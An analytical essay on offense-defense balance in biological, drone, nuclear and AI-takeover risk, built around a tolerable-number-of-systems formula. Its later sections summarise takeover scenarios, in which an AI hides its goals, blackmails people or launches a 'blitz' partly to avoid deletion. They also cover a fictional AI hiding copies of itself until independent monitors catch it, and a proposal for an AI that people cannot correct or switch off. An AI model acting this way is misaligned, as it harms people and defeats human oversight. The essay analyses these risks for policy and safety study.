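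Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 shouldn't count as crossing CB-2, but he reasonably asks what score would have counted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to the threshold among the changes since the previous report, so "not crossed" in June and "not crossed" in November may mean slightly different things. The company that sells the model also decides whether it has crossed the threshold, which is a reason to want outside reviews like MCNAIR's.

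For N*, CB-1 matters more than CB-2, because far more people have a science degree than a well-funded weapons team. For now, Anthropic restricts access to these capabilities. Its public model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5, while organizations that need more can apply for access to Mythos through a verification program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But if Mythos Preview did cross CB-1, the adaptation buffer for that capability began no later than April 2026. It will end when someone steals a model with that capability or an open-weight model reaches it.

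### How many people would try

Past attacks are a poor guide to the attempt rate. Amodei notes that several people and groups have killed with bombs, nerve gas or anthrax, but none of them used a contagious agent. He thinks they lacked the ability. He also argues that ability and motive have tended not to occur together, because someone with the training to cause a pandemic usually has a career, a stable life and a lot to lose. AI could give the ability to people who have only the motive.

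Amodei takes seriously the objection that few people able to make a biological weapon would use one. An attacker might catch the disease, couldn't easily choose the victims and would have to persist for months, which many violent people are too impulsive to do. He still considers this weak protection, since ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have spent a long time preparing. He thinks an attack is unlikely immediately after the means become widely available, but he expects the risk to add up over millions of people and several years.

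Limited newer evidence concerns people who do have training. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). These cases shouldn't go into the formula as attempts, because research that *could* support a weapon may have a legitimate purpose. But they count against assuming that everyone with the relevant skills is harmless. Anthropic could block these users only because they were using its service.

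### Which defenses would help most

A good biological defense covers everyone, works quickly and doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. None of the main candidates does all three.

| Defense | Does it cover everyone? | Does it work on an unknown pathogen? | How soon does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Only if nearly all suppliers take part | Partly | Before an attack |
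| Early detection | Yes, if authorities act on the warning | Yes, with broad enough testing | Days or weeks sooner than otherwise |
| Protective equipment | Person by person | Mostly | At once, if people already have it |
| Air cleaning | Building by building | Mostly, for airborne disease | At once, if already installed |
| Vaccines | Dose by dose | No, with current designs | After months |

In **synthesis screening**, companies that make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences, which could stop an attack before anyone gets ill. In January 2026, however, no US federal rule required it, and Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. Suppliers that don't screen keep an attacker's chance of success above some minimum, as undefended companies do in cybersecurity. Dangerous sequences are also harder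 to recognize when AI has helped to design something new, so Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of OpenAI's partners, is working on screening based on what a sequence does.

**Early detection** works by giving every other defense more time. In the earlier example, noticing the outbreak 15 days sooner means three fewer doublings, so one-eighth as many people have the disease when the response begins. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Much of the benefit is lost if officials then take two weeks to decide whether the signal is real.

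**Protective equipment and air cleaning** can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If a share *c* of infections happens in protected places, and protection cuts infections there by a fraction *e*, the number becomes

3 × (1 − c × e)

If *c* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.5, each person infects 1.8 others, so the outbreak grows more slowly. If *e* is 0.85, the number falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. Unlike a company that installs a patch, a building that cleans its air also helps people outside it, because its occupants catch and pass on fewer infections. An attacker who wants a pandemic can't avoid this effect simply by starting in an unprotected building.

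Slower spread also makes vaccines much more useful. If protection lengthens the doubling time from five days to ten, about 10,000 people will have caught the disease after 100 days instead of ten million. Protection and vaccines together could stop a catastrophe, even though either alone might be too weak.

Respirators and clean air do not yet provide this protection. Amodei lists far-UVC, a germicidal ultraviolet light meant to be safe around people, under research and development, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says AI may speed up the development and deployment of such measures. An estimate of today's N* should therefore give them little weight.

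**Faster vaccines** are closer, since mRNA vaccines can already be tailored to a particular virus. But a new vaccine still needs approval. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through US or European regulators. Emergency procedures can be far faster, as they were during Covid. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, and thinks reforming approvals may help with biodefense. After approval, factories still have to make the doses, and people have to accept them.

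Neither Amodei nor OpenAI's plan estimates the cost of air cleaning, equipment stockpiles or a faster vaccine system. Amodei does give a cost for one preventive measure, the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests, which account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. That is little compared with the cost of a pandemic, but a company could save money by dropping the classifiers, and he worries that competition will tempt some to do so. The most useful missing figure is probably the cost of halving indoor transmission across a country, because the same figure would apply to many pathogens and attackers.

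### Whether AI can reverse the asymmetry

OpenAI has made the most explicit attempt to use AI for biological defense. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and in May it launched a program to provide the model to vetted defenders. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI promises them free access and technical help.

The first partners besides Fourth Eon include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is working on treatments and vaccines, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which plans to use the model to screen enzymes. CEPI also has access for its work on faster vaccine development. The announcement describes what the partners hope to do, but doesn't report that anyone has detected an outbreak sooner or developed a vaccine faster.

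OpenAI's action plan of June 2026 requires that resilience grow faster than risk in such programs. It also promises to measure both, which would be very helpful. To change an estimate of N*, OpenAI would have to show that its partners had cut the time to a usable vaccine or made screening catch more dangerous orders, and a count of institutions with access wouldn't show either.

Amodei accepts that technology could eventually shift the balance toward defense, and thinks AI should help. Until then, he expects preventive safeguards to be the main protection. Bengio and colleagues also say AI-assisted detection and drug development will probably be a key part of the response, partly because current safeguards are limited. The disagreement is mostly about how soon AI will strengthen defense, and whether it will strengthen attack first.

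OpenAI's plan describes biology as physical, in that progress depends on laboratories, materials, factories, hospitals and trust. These requirements limit attackers, as Hong's trial suggests, but in one respect they limit defenders even more, because an attacker needs to make a working pathogen only once, while defenders may need billions of doses. If AI removes only the intellectual bottlenecks, both sides gain and the outcome depends on the physical ones, which favors defenses built and installed beforehand.

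Skeptics of AI's biological risk have a good case that most novices today would fail, but this doesn't show that defense has the advantage. A society may have an excellent record despite very poor defenses if it has never faced a competent attack.

### Why the tolerable number comes out low

Unlike most cyberattacks, a contagious pathogen has no clear limit on the damage it can do. Its spread doesn't depend on the attacker's remaining money, and the harm could range from a few deaths to millions or more. The accepted risk of the worst outcomes therefore has to be very small.

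Take an accepted risk of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, and suppose each uncontrolled system leads to one serious attempt every thousand years. If the skeptics are right and only one attempt in 100,000 would cause a catastrophe, then

N* = 0.0001 / (0.001 × 0.00001) = 10,000

If the pessimists are right and one attempt in 50 would succeed, N* is 5. These figures are invented, but a gap of that size is realistic given how little anyone has measured.

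Now suppose an analyst thinks the skeptics are 90 percent likely to be right. As in the earlier example, the analyst should average the chances of catastrophe, which gives

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002

and an N* of only about 50. Nearly all of that chance comes from the 10 percent possibility that the pessimists are right. Becoming 99 percent sure of the skeptics' view would raise N* to about 480. If thousands of people are likely to run a single open-weight release, both numbers are too low to permit it.

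Better defenses could raise N* even if the argument is never settled. If air cleaning, detection and vaccines together stopped 99 percent of the attacks that would otherwise become catastrophes, N* would rise from about 50 to about 5,000. But the defenses would have to work under the pessimists' assumptions, against a capable attacker using a new pathogen.

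## Estimating the balance in physical attack

Drone warfare provides more real data on attack and defense together than any other field. Outsiders can often find the prices both sides pay for hardware, and Ukraine regularly publishes how many attacks it stops. But the data comes mostly from wars involving states, so it's a better guide to what armies can do than to what someone with a stolen AI model could do.

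### The price of canceling one more weapon

The usual measure here is the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is what a defender has to spend to cancel one more of the attacker's weapons, divided by what that weapon cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, illustrates it with missile defense. If another nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10:1, and the attacker can outbuild the defense at a tenth of the price. (This is upside down compared with Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, so a high number now favors offense.)

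In the 1980s Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, wanted American missile defense to meet the same kind of test by being "cost-effective at the margin". According to *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022), critics of missile defense came to like the test because it seemed unlikely that an interceptor would ever cost less than a missile.

News reports often calculate the cost ratio from two prices, such as those of a $2 million US Navy missile and the $2,000 Houthi drone it shot down over the Red Sea. In *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Wes Rumbaugh objects that this leaves out the value of what the missile protects. The Navy was defending a route that carried about 10 percent of the world's seaborne trade, and one of its own ships costs roughly $2 billion.

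Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* likewise compares an interceptor's cost with the loss it prevents. *Реактивные "Шахеды" изменяют цену защиты* (2026), from the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua, shows how to do this. Suppose a hit on a factory would cost $2 million, and an extra layer of defense cuts the chance of a hit from 20 to 15 percent. The layer prevents an average of $100,000 of damage per attack, so it's worth having if it costs less than that per attack.

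That calculation shows whether a defense is worth buying, but not whether the defender can keep paying for it. If the layer costs $90,000 per attack and each attack costs the enemy $35,000, the defender is right to buy it but still spends more than twice as much as the enemy. Rumbaugh accepts this, and thinks the United States can't "play catch" with Houthi missiles forever, but that air defense gives it time to end the threat some other way.

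An interceptor's price also leaves out the cost of misses. In another of Delo.ua's examples, a unit uses 200 interceptors at $10,000 each to bring down 100 drones and spends $400,000 more on radar, crews and upkeep, so each drone brought down costs $24,000. A $20,000 missile that hits every time would cost less in ammunition than $10,000 interceptor drones that take three tries per hit.

### How interceptor drones changed the ratio

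The Shahed is an Iranian-designed drone that flies hundreds of miles and explodes on its target. Russia now builds its own versions. When Ukraine used a Patriot missile against one, the missile cost about 85 times as much as the drone, according to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026).

Defense was already improving when figures like that led some people to conclude that it had lost. The Center for War/Peace Studies' *Offense Without Limits*, for example, claimed in October 2025 that drone attacks scale up exponentially and defense only linearly. By then Ukraine was mass-producing small drones that chase a Shahed and ram it or explode beside it. It made 100,000 of these interceptors in 2025. By early 2026 they accounted for a third of the Russian aerial targets it destroyed, and in February for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds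 brought down over Kyiv.

The prices below come from Military Times, Delo.ua, Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) and Siegel's *Pentagon Studies Ukraine Drone War Innovations & Cost Efficiencies*.

| Weapon | Use | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya drone | Attack near the front | $1,500 |
| Shahed drone | Long-range attack | $35,000 |
| Lancet drone | Attack near the front | up to $68,000 |
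| Gepard anti-aircraft gun | Defense | €560 per round |
| Interceptor drone | Defense | $2,100–5,000 |
| Jet-powered interceptor drone | Defense | under $10,000 |
| NASAMS missile | Defense | $1 million |
| Patriot missile | Defense | $3–5 million |

In February 2026, interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or roughly four sorties per kill. At $3,000 to $5,000 per interceptor, each kill cost between $13,000 and $21,000. This probably overstates the cost of ammunition, because some interceptors may have returned unused, but it leaves out radar and crews. Against a $35,000 Shahed, the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is then around 1:2, compared with 85:1 for a Patriot. Guns can be cheap too, though a Gepard that needs 50 rounds per drone would use €28,000 worth of ammunition.

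Russia has adapted by sending foam and plywood decoys, which made up about 40 percent of its launches in December 2025, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). A decoy succeeds if it diverts a $5,000 interceptor. Russia also fitted Shaheds with jet engines that roughly double their top speed, so the cheapest interceptors can't catch them.

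### What gets through

| Target | Period | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Lancets and Molniyas near the front | 29 October–4 November 2026 | 91% |
| Propeller-driven Shaheds | October 2026 | 89% |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | October 2026 | 66% |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | 22–28 November 2026 | 77% |
| Ballistic missiles fired at Ukraine | 2026 | 10% |

The drone figures come from Ukraine's General Staff, which has an interest in reporting success. Libertad Digital reports the figures for the front, and UA.News reports the others in *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The missile figure is from CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026). In the Middle East, defenders detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in the first week of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran,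 and Gulf states reported stopping 80 to 90 percent of what was fired at them, according to Siegel.

Even at these rates, Ukraine failed to stop 1,614 Shaheds in October alone. Russia can sustain its drone losses. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* puts the Shahed's hit rate below 10 percent and still ranks it as the most cost-effective munition in Russia's long-range arsenal. At ten Shaheds per hit, each hit costs $350,000, less than a single NASAMS missile.

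Ballistic missiles are a different problem because they arrive at several kilometers per second and only expensive interceptors can stop them. On 7 November Ukraine shot down only four of 36, and President Zelensky blamed a shortage of Patriot missiles. Delo.ua assumes that each kill takes two $5 million interceptors, so stopping 100 more missiles would cost about $1 billion. Yet when Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024, only a handful got through, according to the Modern War Institute. The missiles weren't identical, but Israel also had the interceptors in stock. In October the US approved the sale of 500 Patriot missiles, but Ukraine may not start receiving them until late 2030.

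### What AI guidance adds

AI had done little for Ukraine's interceptors as of early 2026. A commander told Military Times that his pilots mostly fly by hand because the AI features sometimes don't work, and that his main need is better radar. Reliable automatic guidance would still help a lot. It would ease the shortage of skilled pilots, and if it halved the sorties per kill, it would halve the ammunition bill.

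The attacker's gain could be larger, because AI guidance might defeat jamming, the cheapest defense. Jamming a drone's satellite navigation uses no ammunition, and CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* cites a Ukrainian official's claim that it neutralizes nearly half the Shaheds on some nights. A drone that recognizes its target through a camera doesn't need a satellite signal for the last stretch of its flight. Russia has already fitted some Shaheds with cameras with built-in computer vision, although many of these drones still rely on a human operator watching the video. If AI made jamming useless, Ukraine would have to shoot down drones that it now sends off course at almost no cost.

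### Why copying software doesn't copy weapons

An uncontrolled AI system can supply the design of a drone and perhaps fly it, but somebody still has to obtain engines and explosives, assemble the drone, and move it within range. Even Russia needed a lot of help. It signed a $1.75 billion production deal with Iran, set up two factories, and bought engines and antennas from China. Its output rose from about 2,800 drones in all of 2023 to 5,800 a month in 2026, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. A large state at war thus took about three years to increase its annual rate of production 25-fold, while someone with a copied model can make 25 more copies in an afternoon.

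Production also leaves traces. Analysts know where both Russian factories are, and they identify suppliers from the wreckage. Russia also needs launch sites, and was using seven as of early 2025 (Re: Russia). Only nine states have nuclear weapons so far, but Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expects AI to help both those who hide weapons programs and those who look for them, so the traces may become easier to disguise.

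AI would speed up some of this work more than the rest. Russian and Chinese suppliers produced new anti-jamming antennas for the Shahed every few months in 2025. The switch to jets took much longer. An Iranian jet-powered version appeared in January 2024, but its airframe couldn't withstand high-speed flight, and Russia's redesigned models arrived only in 2026. Faster design would have shortened that delay, but Russia would still have had to rebuild its production lines.

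The physical limit is weakest for small drones. The Independent's *Ukraine is leveraging its powerful* reports that interceptor drones went from prototype to mass production in a few months, with prices starting at $1,000. A workshop that can build those can also build attack drones. Transport isn't a reliable obstacle either, since Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

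Widespread robots could remove most of the limit. Suppose a country has ten million household and delivery robots that receive updates over the internet, and an attacker takes over 1 percent of them through a shared flaw. The attacker then has 100,000 machines without having built or shipped any. The harm they could do would depend on their strength and on whether their owners could switch them off by hand. Highly automated factories would also weaken the limit, because a small group could produce weapons without hiring workers who might report it.

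### When better defense protects a first strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on the *second strike*, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile defense can undermine this. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and its rival can intercept 50. The defense barely helps against a full attack, because 950 warheads get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 96 percent of the arsenal, only 40 warheads are left, and the defense can stop them all. Buying defenses can therefore shift the compound balance toward offense, because even a weak defense may be enough to protect a state that strikes first.

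Pimpale argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming nuclear strike practical by the mid-2030s. Finding every submarine and mobile launcher and intercepting the surviving missiles has been too expensive, but AI could make it cheap by automating most of the engineering. Satellites with radar and lasers would look for submarines, underwater drones would follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors would wait in orbit. If interceptors fell to $100,000 each while missiles still cost $1 million, the ratio of interceptor cost to missile cost would go from 10:1 to 1:10. Pimpale's longer *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to develop this capability.

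The cost figures support this only in part. At two launch companies that Pimpale examines, research, administration and sales account for 49 to 69 percent of spending. If AI made this work free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall a hundredfold, parts, testing and assembly would also have to become far cheaper. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this for parts. For example, a device that satellites use to orient themselves can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

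Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue the opposite in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar and most other signals, submarines are quiet enough that they sometimes collide, and one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Cheap measures such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and recordings of submarine noise also make launchers and submarines harder to find. Decoys usually cost less than the interceptors fired at them. The US is discussing a missile defense that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. Nobody could test the whole plan before relying on it.

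The attacker also needs very high confidence of success. If a rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent. If missile defense could stop the missiles from up to three surviving launchers, the chance of success would rise to 98 percent, which is why Pimpale considers missile defense the key to the plan. But that calculation assumes that the strikes succeed or fail independently, and a decoy that fools the attacker's software once will probably fool it many times. A single surviving submarine could also overwhelm the defense.

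Edward Geist goes further and thinks AI may strengthen deterrence by making deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

The disagreement is largely about speed. Pimpale concedes that keeping the ability to retaliate tends to be easier than building a defense, but thinks the leader in AI could improve its weapons faster than its rival could respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that nuclear weapons only buy time for a state without a comparable AI industry. Lalwani acknowledges that a very fast takeoff could change her assessment. If progress is slow enough for rivals to see satellites and interceptors being launched and respond, her side has the better argument. Ukraine's cheap interceptors don't change this, because they chase drones at a few hundred kilometers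 an hour, while warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound.

War could become more likely well before anyone can carry out such a strike. Fear of one could lead states to build more weapons, sabotage a rival's AI projects, or prepare to launch on the first warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, also expect states to take high-risk steps to keep their ability to retaliate.

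### States, armed groups and lone actors

For **states**, the danger comes from the gap between rivals. N* is the wrong measure of this danger, because a government with its own factories and AI doesn't need an uncontrolled system. The spread of open-weight models might even narrow the gap slightly, because a lagging state could use them to improve its defenses. That would be a benefit of proliferation, to weigh against the extra risk from everyone else who gets the same models.

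**Armed groups** can use AI to replace engineers and pilots, but they still need hardware. The Houthis got missiles from Iran, and Western navies spend between two and 100 times as much to stop their attacks as the Houthis spend to launch them, according to JAPCC's *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*. The formula should therefore count only groups that have both a capable model and a supply of weapons. Suppose 10,000 people have a model but only 30 groups also have the weapons. If each group makes one serious attack a year and one attack in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 3 percent. Another 10,000 people getting the model without weapons would not change that risk, but a government that armed ten more groups would raise it to 4 percent.

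**Lone actors** would often succeed on a small scale, because most places have no air defense. In January 2024, a single drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, even though the base had some protection. For attacks of this size, the appropriate limit is on expected losses. If each uncontrolled system leads to one drone attack per thousand years, 90 percent of attacks succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage, a society willing to lose $1 billion a year could tolerate about 110,000 systems. That number is far higher than the numbers for biology because a person with a workshop can build only a limited number of drones. It would no longer hold if the same person could take over 100,000 robots.

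## Combining the domains when the attacker chooses where to strike

Suppose separate estimates for the same AI system give an N* of 1,000 for cyberattack, 200 for physical attack and 5 for biological attack. If the people who have these systems can attack in any domain, the combined N* is about 5, and using the average of about 400 would be a serious mistake.

To see why, suppose that all three estimates use an accepted risk of 0.01 a year and an attempt rate of 0.01. The chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe is then 0.001 for cyber, 0.005 for physical attack and 0.2 for biology. An attacker who knows these odds and doesn't care about the method picks biology, so

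N* = 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.2) = 5

With 400 systems, such attackers would cause a catastrophe about every 15 months. Making every computer in the world ten times harder to break into wouldn't reduce that rate, because these attackers wouldn't be targeting computers.

### When the risks add

Some attackers do care about the method. A group that wants to black out a rival country may have no use for a pandemic, and a cult that wants a pandemic won't settle for a blackout. If the spread of a model brings in separate attackers for each domain, all at the full attempt rate, their risks add:

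1/N* = 1/1,000 + 1/200 + 1/5 = 0.206

N* is then 4.9, almost the same as before, because biology accounts for nearly all the risk. Adding the risks matters more when the domains have similar N* values. If N* were 15 in each of the three domains, the combined N* would still be 15 if attackers each chose one domain, but would fall to 5 if each domain had its own attackers.

The same sum works for systems that are dangerous in only one domain. With the original figures, 300 systems that can only hack use up 30 percent of the accepted risk, and 60 that can only help with physical attacks use up another 30 percent. The remaining 40 percent leaves room for two systems that can only help with biological attacks, since each uses up 20 percent, as much as 200 hacking systems.

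If attackers instead pick a domain at random, their average chance of success is about 0.07 and N* is about 15. An AI that told them where to strike would bring N* back down to 5 without making any attack easier.

These sums only work if every estimate uses the same accepted risk. The earlier biological example allowed one catastrophe in 10,000 years, and some of the others allowed one in 100, so an analyst would have to redo the estimates with a common limit before combining them.

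The rule also limits how much any one defense can help. Suppose clean air and fast vaccines raise the biological N* from 5 to 1,000. Attackers who don't care about the method then switch to physical attack, so the combined N* rises only to 200. This is still a fortyfold improvement, which no amount of spending on the other two domains could have achieved.

### How one domain opens another

Separate estimates leave out attacks that cross domains. In the example, a physical attack has a 0.005 chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose attackers have a 10 percent chance of taking over a large fleet of delivery robots through a software flaw, and half of the attacks with those robots end in catastrophe. An attack by this route has a 0.05 chance of causing a catastrophe, which lowers the N* for physical attack from 200 to 20. A cybersecurity analyst might count the break-in as an ordinary one, while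 a drone analyst might assume that attackers have to build their own machines.

A break-in can provide money for equipment, or access to a respected laboratory's account with a DNA supplier. Attacks in two domains can also help each other when they happen together. For example, an outbreak spreads further if hackers have shut down the laboratories that would have detected it.

Listing complete routes to a catastrophe is therefore better than scoring each domain. Long routes also have an advantage for defenders, who can block them at any step. A manual off switch on each robot could block the route above even if the software flaw remained.

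### Two ways an AI might take over

An AI acting for itself may be the attacker best able to combine domains. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), otto.barten and Martin consider whether AI that does what its operators want could stop hostile AI capable of seizing control from humanity, and they describe two scenarios.

In the first scenario, companies and perhaps governments come to depend on an AI that hides its goals. It gradually gains control of factories and robots, then strikes suddenly, perhaps with engineered diseases or a robot army, while disabling military command.

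The second is a "blitz" by a weaker AI during or soon after its development. It might attack power, finance and communications at once, try to get someone to make a known pathogen, and blackmail people for money or help. It would aim to cause enough chaos that it could survive and gather resources.

A hostile AI might attempt a blitz even though it would be unlikely to succeed, according to otto.barten and Martin, though some people expect it to wait until it is sure to win. The AI may expect its developer to delete or replace it soon, want something less than world control, or overestimate its chances.

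Their estimates of the current balance cover more than the usual three domains:

| Domain | Current balance | Some of the main uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favors offense | Whether detection can keep up with new pathogens |
| Cyber | Moderately favors offense | How far programmers can prove code secure, and how quickly defenders adopt new tools |
| Persuading whole populations | Unclear, perhaps offense | Whether truth tends to win |
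| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Whether AI advisers can protect people from tailored manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on context | Speed of response, and new weapons |
| Control of economic niches | Uncertain | How much money a hostile AI needs, and how much it can get illegally |

The post calls these assessments speculative. They aren't based on costs or success rates, so nobody can convert them into values of N*. The rows on persuasion and money are still useful because they describe steps that many attack routes share. For example, an AI could get past a locked door by persuading a technician to open it instead of exploiting a flaw in the lock.

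### The single domain theorem

The post combines its domains with what it calls the *single domain theorem*: if offense can win in one domain that is sufficient for takeover, the whole defense fails. This is a warning about the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect layers cover holes in one another. If three independent layers each stop 90 percent of attacks, only one in 1,000 gets through. But if some route avoids two of the layers, one in ten attacks on that route gets through, and the attacker will choose that route.

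The theorem is close to true by definition. A domain is "sufficient" if winning there is enough, so the attacker doesn't have to win anywhere else. In the formula for N*, the theorem is the extreme case where *s* is 1 in one domain. In the example above, N* is then 1, however good the other defenses are.

The main dispute is over which domains are sufficient. otto.barten and Martin suggest long-term planning, manipulation, hacking and inventing new technology as important candidates, and think an extremely deadly bioweapon might plausibly be enough. Planning doesn't really belong on the list, because it helps in every domain and no one can seize anything with planning alone. Hacking may be sufficient only if it gives access to weapons, robots or a lot of money.

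A bioweapon alone could clearly cause a catastrophe, but takeover is harder. Computers need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, so an AI that killed most people before it had robots to replace them might not outlast them by much. It could threaten to release the pathogen instead, but it would have to make people believe the threat and keep them from finding its servers. So probably fewer of the domains are sufficient on their own for takeover than for catastrophe. This is only somewhat reassuring, because N* is defined by catastrophes, whether or not anyone ends up in charge.

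The post also describes a fictional case in which the layers work. An AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests and then starts hiding copies of itself in its partners' systems. Separate security and monitoring systems detect the unusual traffic and computing use, other AI tools help people understand the warnings, and the operators isolate LogiCore-7 in time. This success depends on the monitors being independent of LogiCore-7. If they had run on the same model, they might have missed the signs or even helped hide them.

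### Why well-behaved AI might fail to stop the rest

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-behaved AI would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from AI that had escaped control. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

Byrnes starts from the premise that the balance favors offense. This premise is stronger for some attacks than others, but under the combining rule, his argument only needs offense to have a large advantage in one sufficient domain.

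Even if an AI is well behaved, its owners may not be able to tell, so they will hesitate to trust it with the freedom it needs to fight, whereas an escaped AI doesn't need anyone's permission. Cybersecurity already has a mild version of this problem, because each defensive action is delayed until a person approves it.

Defenders also have limited resources. Byrnes thinks it may be necessary to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI, since stopping it afterward may be too hard. He doesn't expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems.

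The law makes the imbalance worse, according to otto.barten and Martin. A hostile AI can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire people, but a defensive AI has owners who are liable for what it does. A security company's AI may have few legal options beyond its clients' systems. A police AI can act only after someone breaks the law, and only on its own state's territory. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but might start a war. Some owners might also want their AI to take over because they think it would govern better, and refuse to let anyone stop it.

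This legal problem is serious, but governments could partly solve it by giving defensive AI more freedom. However, the post warns that looser rules could be dangerous or make people's lives worse.

Byrnes is left with radical remedies. One is to forcibly prevent everyone from creating AGI. Another is to get around the trust problem by letting a friendly AI defend the world without people being able to correct it or switch it off. A third is to build a massive defense against all AGI after a disaster changes people's minds. The disaster would have to be large enough to persuade governments but small enough to leave them able to act.

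He thinks all of this is unlikely. It's hard to build an AI that is both safe and strong enough, responsible people would be reluctant to use it aggressively, and a mistake in carrying out any of these plans could be disastrous. His pessimism about the remedies is a reason to check whether each premise is as strong as he thinks, though it isn't evidence against his diagnosis.

### The case for the defenders

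Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version of the opposing view in a January 2024 interview with TIME. If someone builds a badly behaved AI, he said, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. He also argued that AI has no desire to dominate unless someone builds that desire in, and that releasing models openly speeds up progress so much that bad actors will always trail.

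The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy very powerful weapons even though the police keep the legal monopoly. This reply works for guns, because one gunman can kill only a limited number of people, but it's much weaker for a weapon that can start a pandemic.

Open release is also hard to reconcile with his claim that defenders will have smarter AI. Attackers get an open-weight model on the same day as everyone else, so the defenders' lead has to come from something other than the model.

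Defenders do have other advantages. Governments and companies have most of the chips and money, and can keep their best models to themselves. A defensive AI can legally use money, staff and communication channels and work openly with the authorities, as otto.barten and Martin acknowledge. A government can order a data center to shut down a suspicious program. An escaped AI has to buy or steal computing power without attracting attention.

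The contest function gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose an escaped AI runs on 1,000 stolen chips and defenders use a million, but each attacking chip is worth 100 defending ones. The defenders' million then counts as 10,000, and the attack has a 9 percent chance of success:

s = 1,000 / (1,000 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09

The defenders are ahead despite offense's hundredfold advantage, but only if all million chips are working against this attack. If the chips belong to a thousand companies that each protect only themselves, the AI can pick one company and have a 99 percent chance of beating it.

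Even 9 percent is too high if the AI keeps trying. If it makes one serious attempt a year and the accepted risk is still 0.01, the world can tolerate one such AI only if defense stops 99 percent of its attempts, and a hundred only if defense stops 99.99 percent. So if dangerous systems are common, it isn't enough for good AI to usually win.

### Using AI to strengthen the defense

Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, has a more detailed plan involving two feedback loops. In the capability loop, capable AI helps to build more capable AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can safely control to make the next generation safer, to measure its risks better and to slow development when necessary. The plan is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop.

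Research on making AI safe is the most important use, in his view, but he also wants AI to make the rest of the world harder to attack. It could rewrite software so that programmers can prove it secure, watch for rogue AI, detect manipulation and help develop vaccines and cheap tests for disease. Ordinary AI businesses would also compete for money that a rogue AI might otherwise have earned easily. (He doubts that this last one deserves much of the effort.)

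Carlsmith's reply to proposals for a single "pivotal act" that saves the world is also relevant to Byrnes's radical remedies. He argues that many people and AI systems could each make a small improvement, none of which has to be dramatic. This is encouraging for patching software, where small improvements accumulate. It helps less if one neglected domain is enough for the attacker, because improvements elsewhere don't protect that domain.

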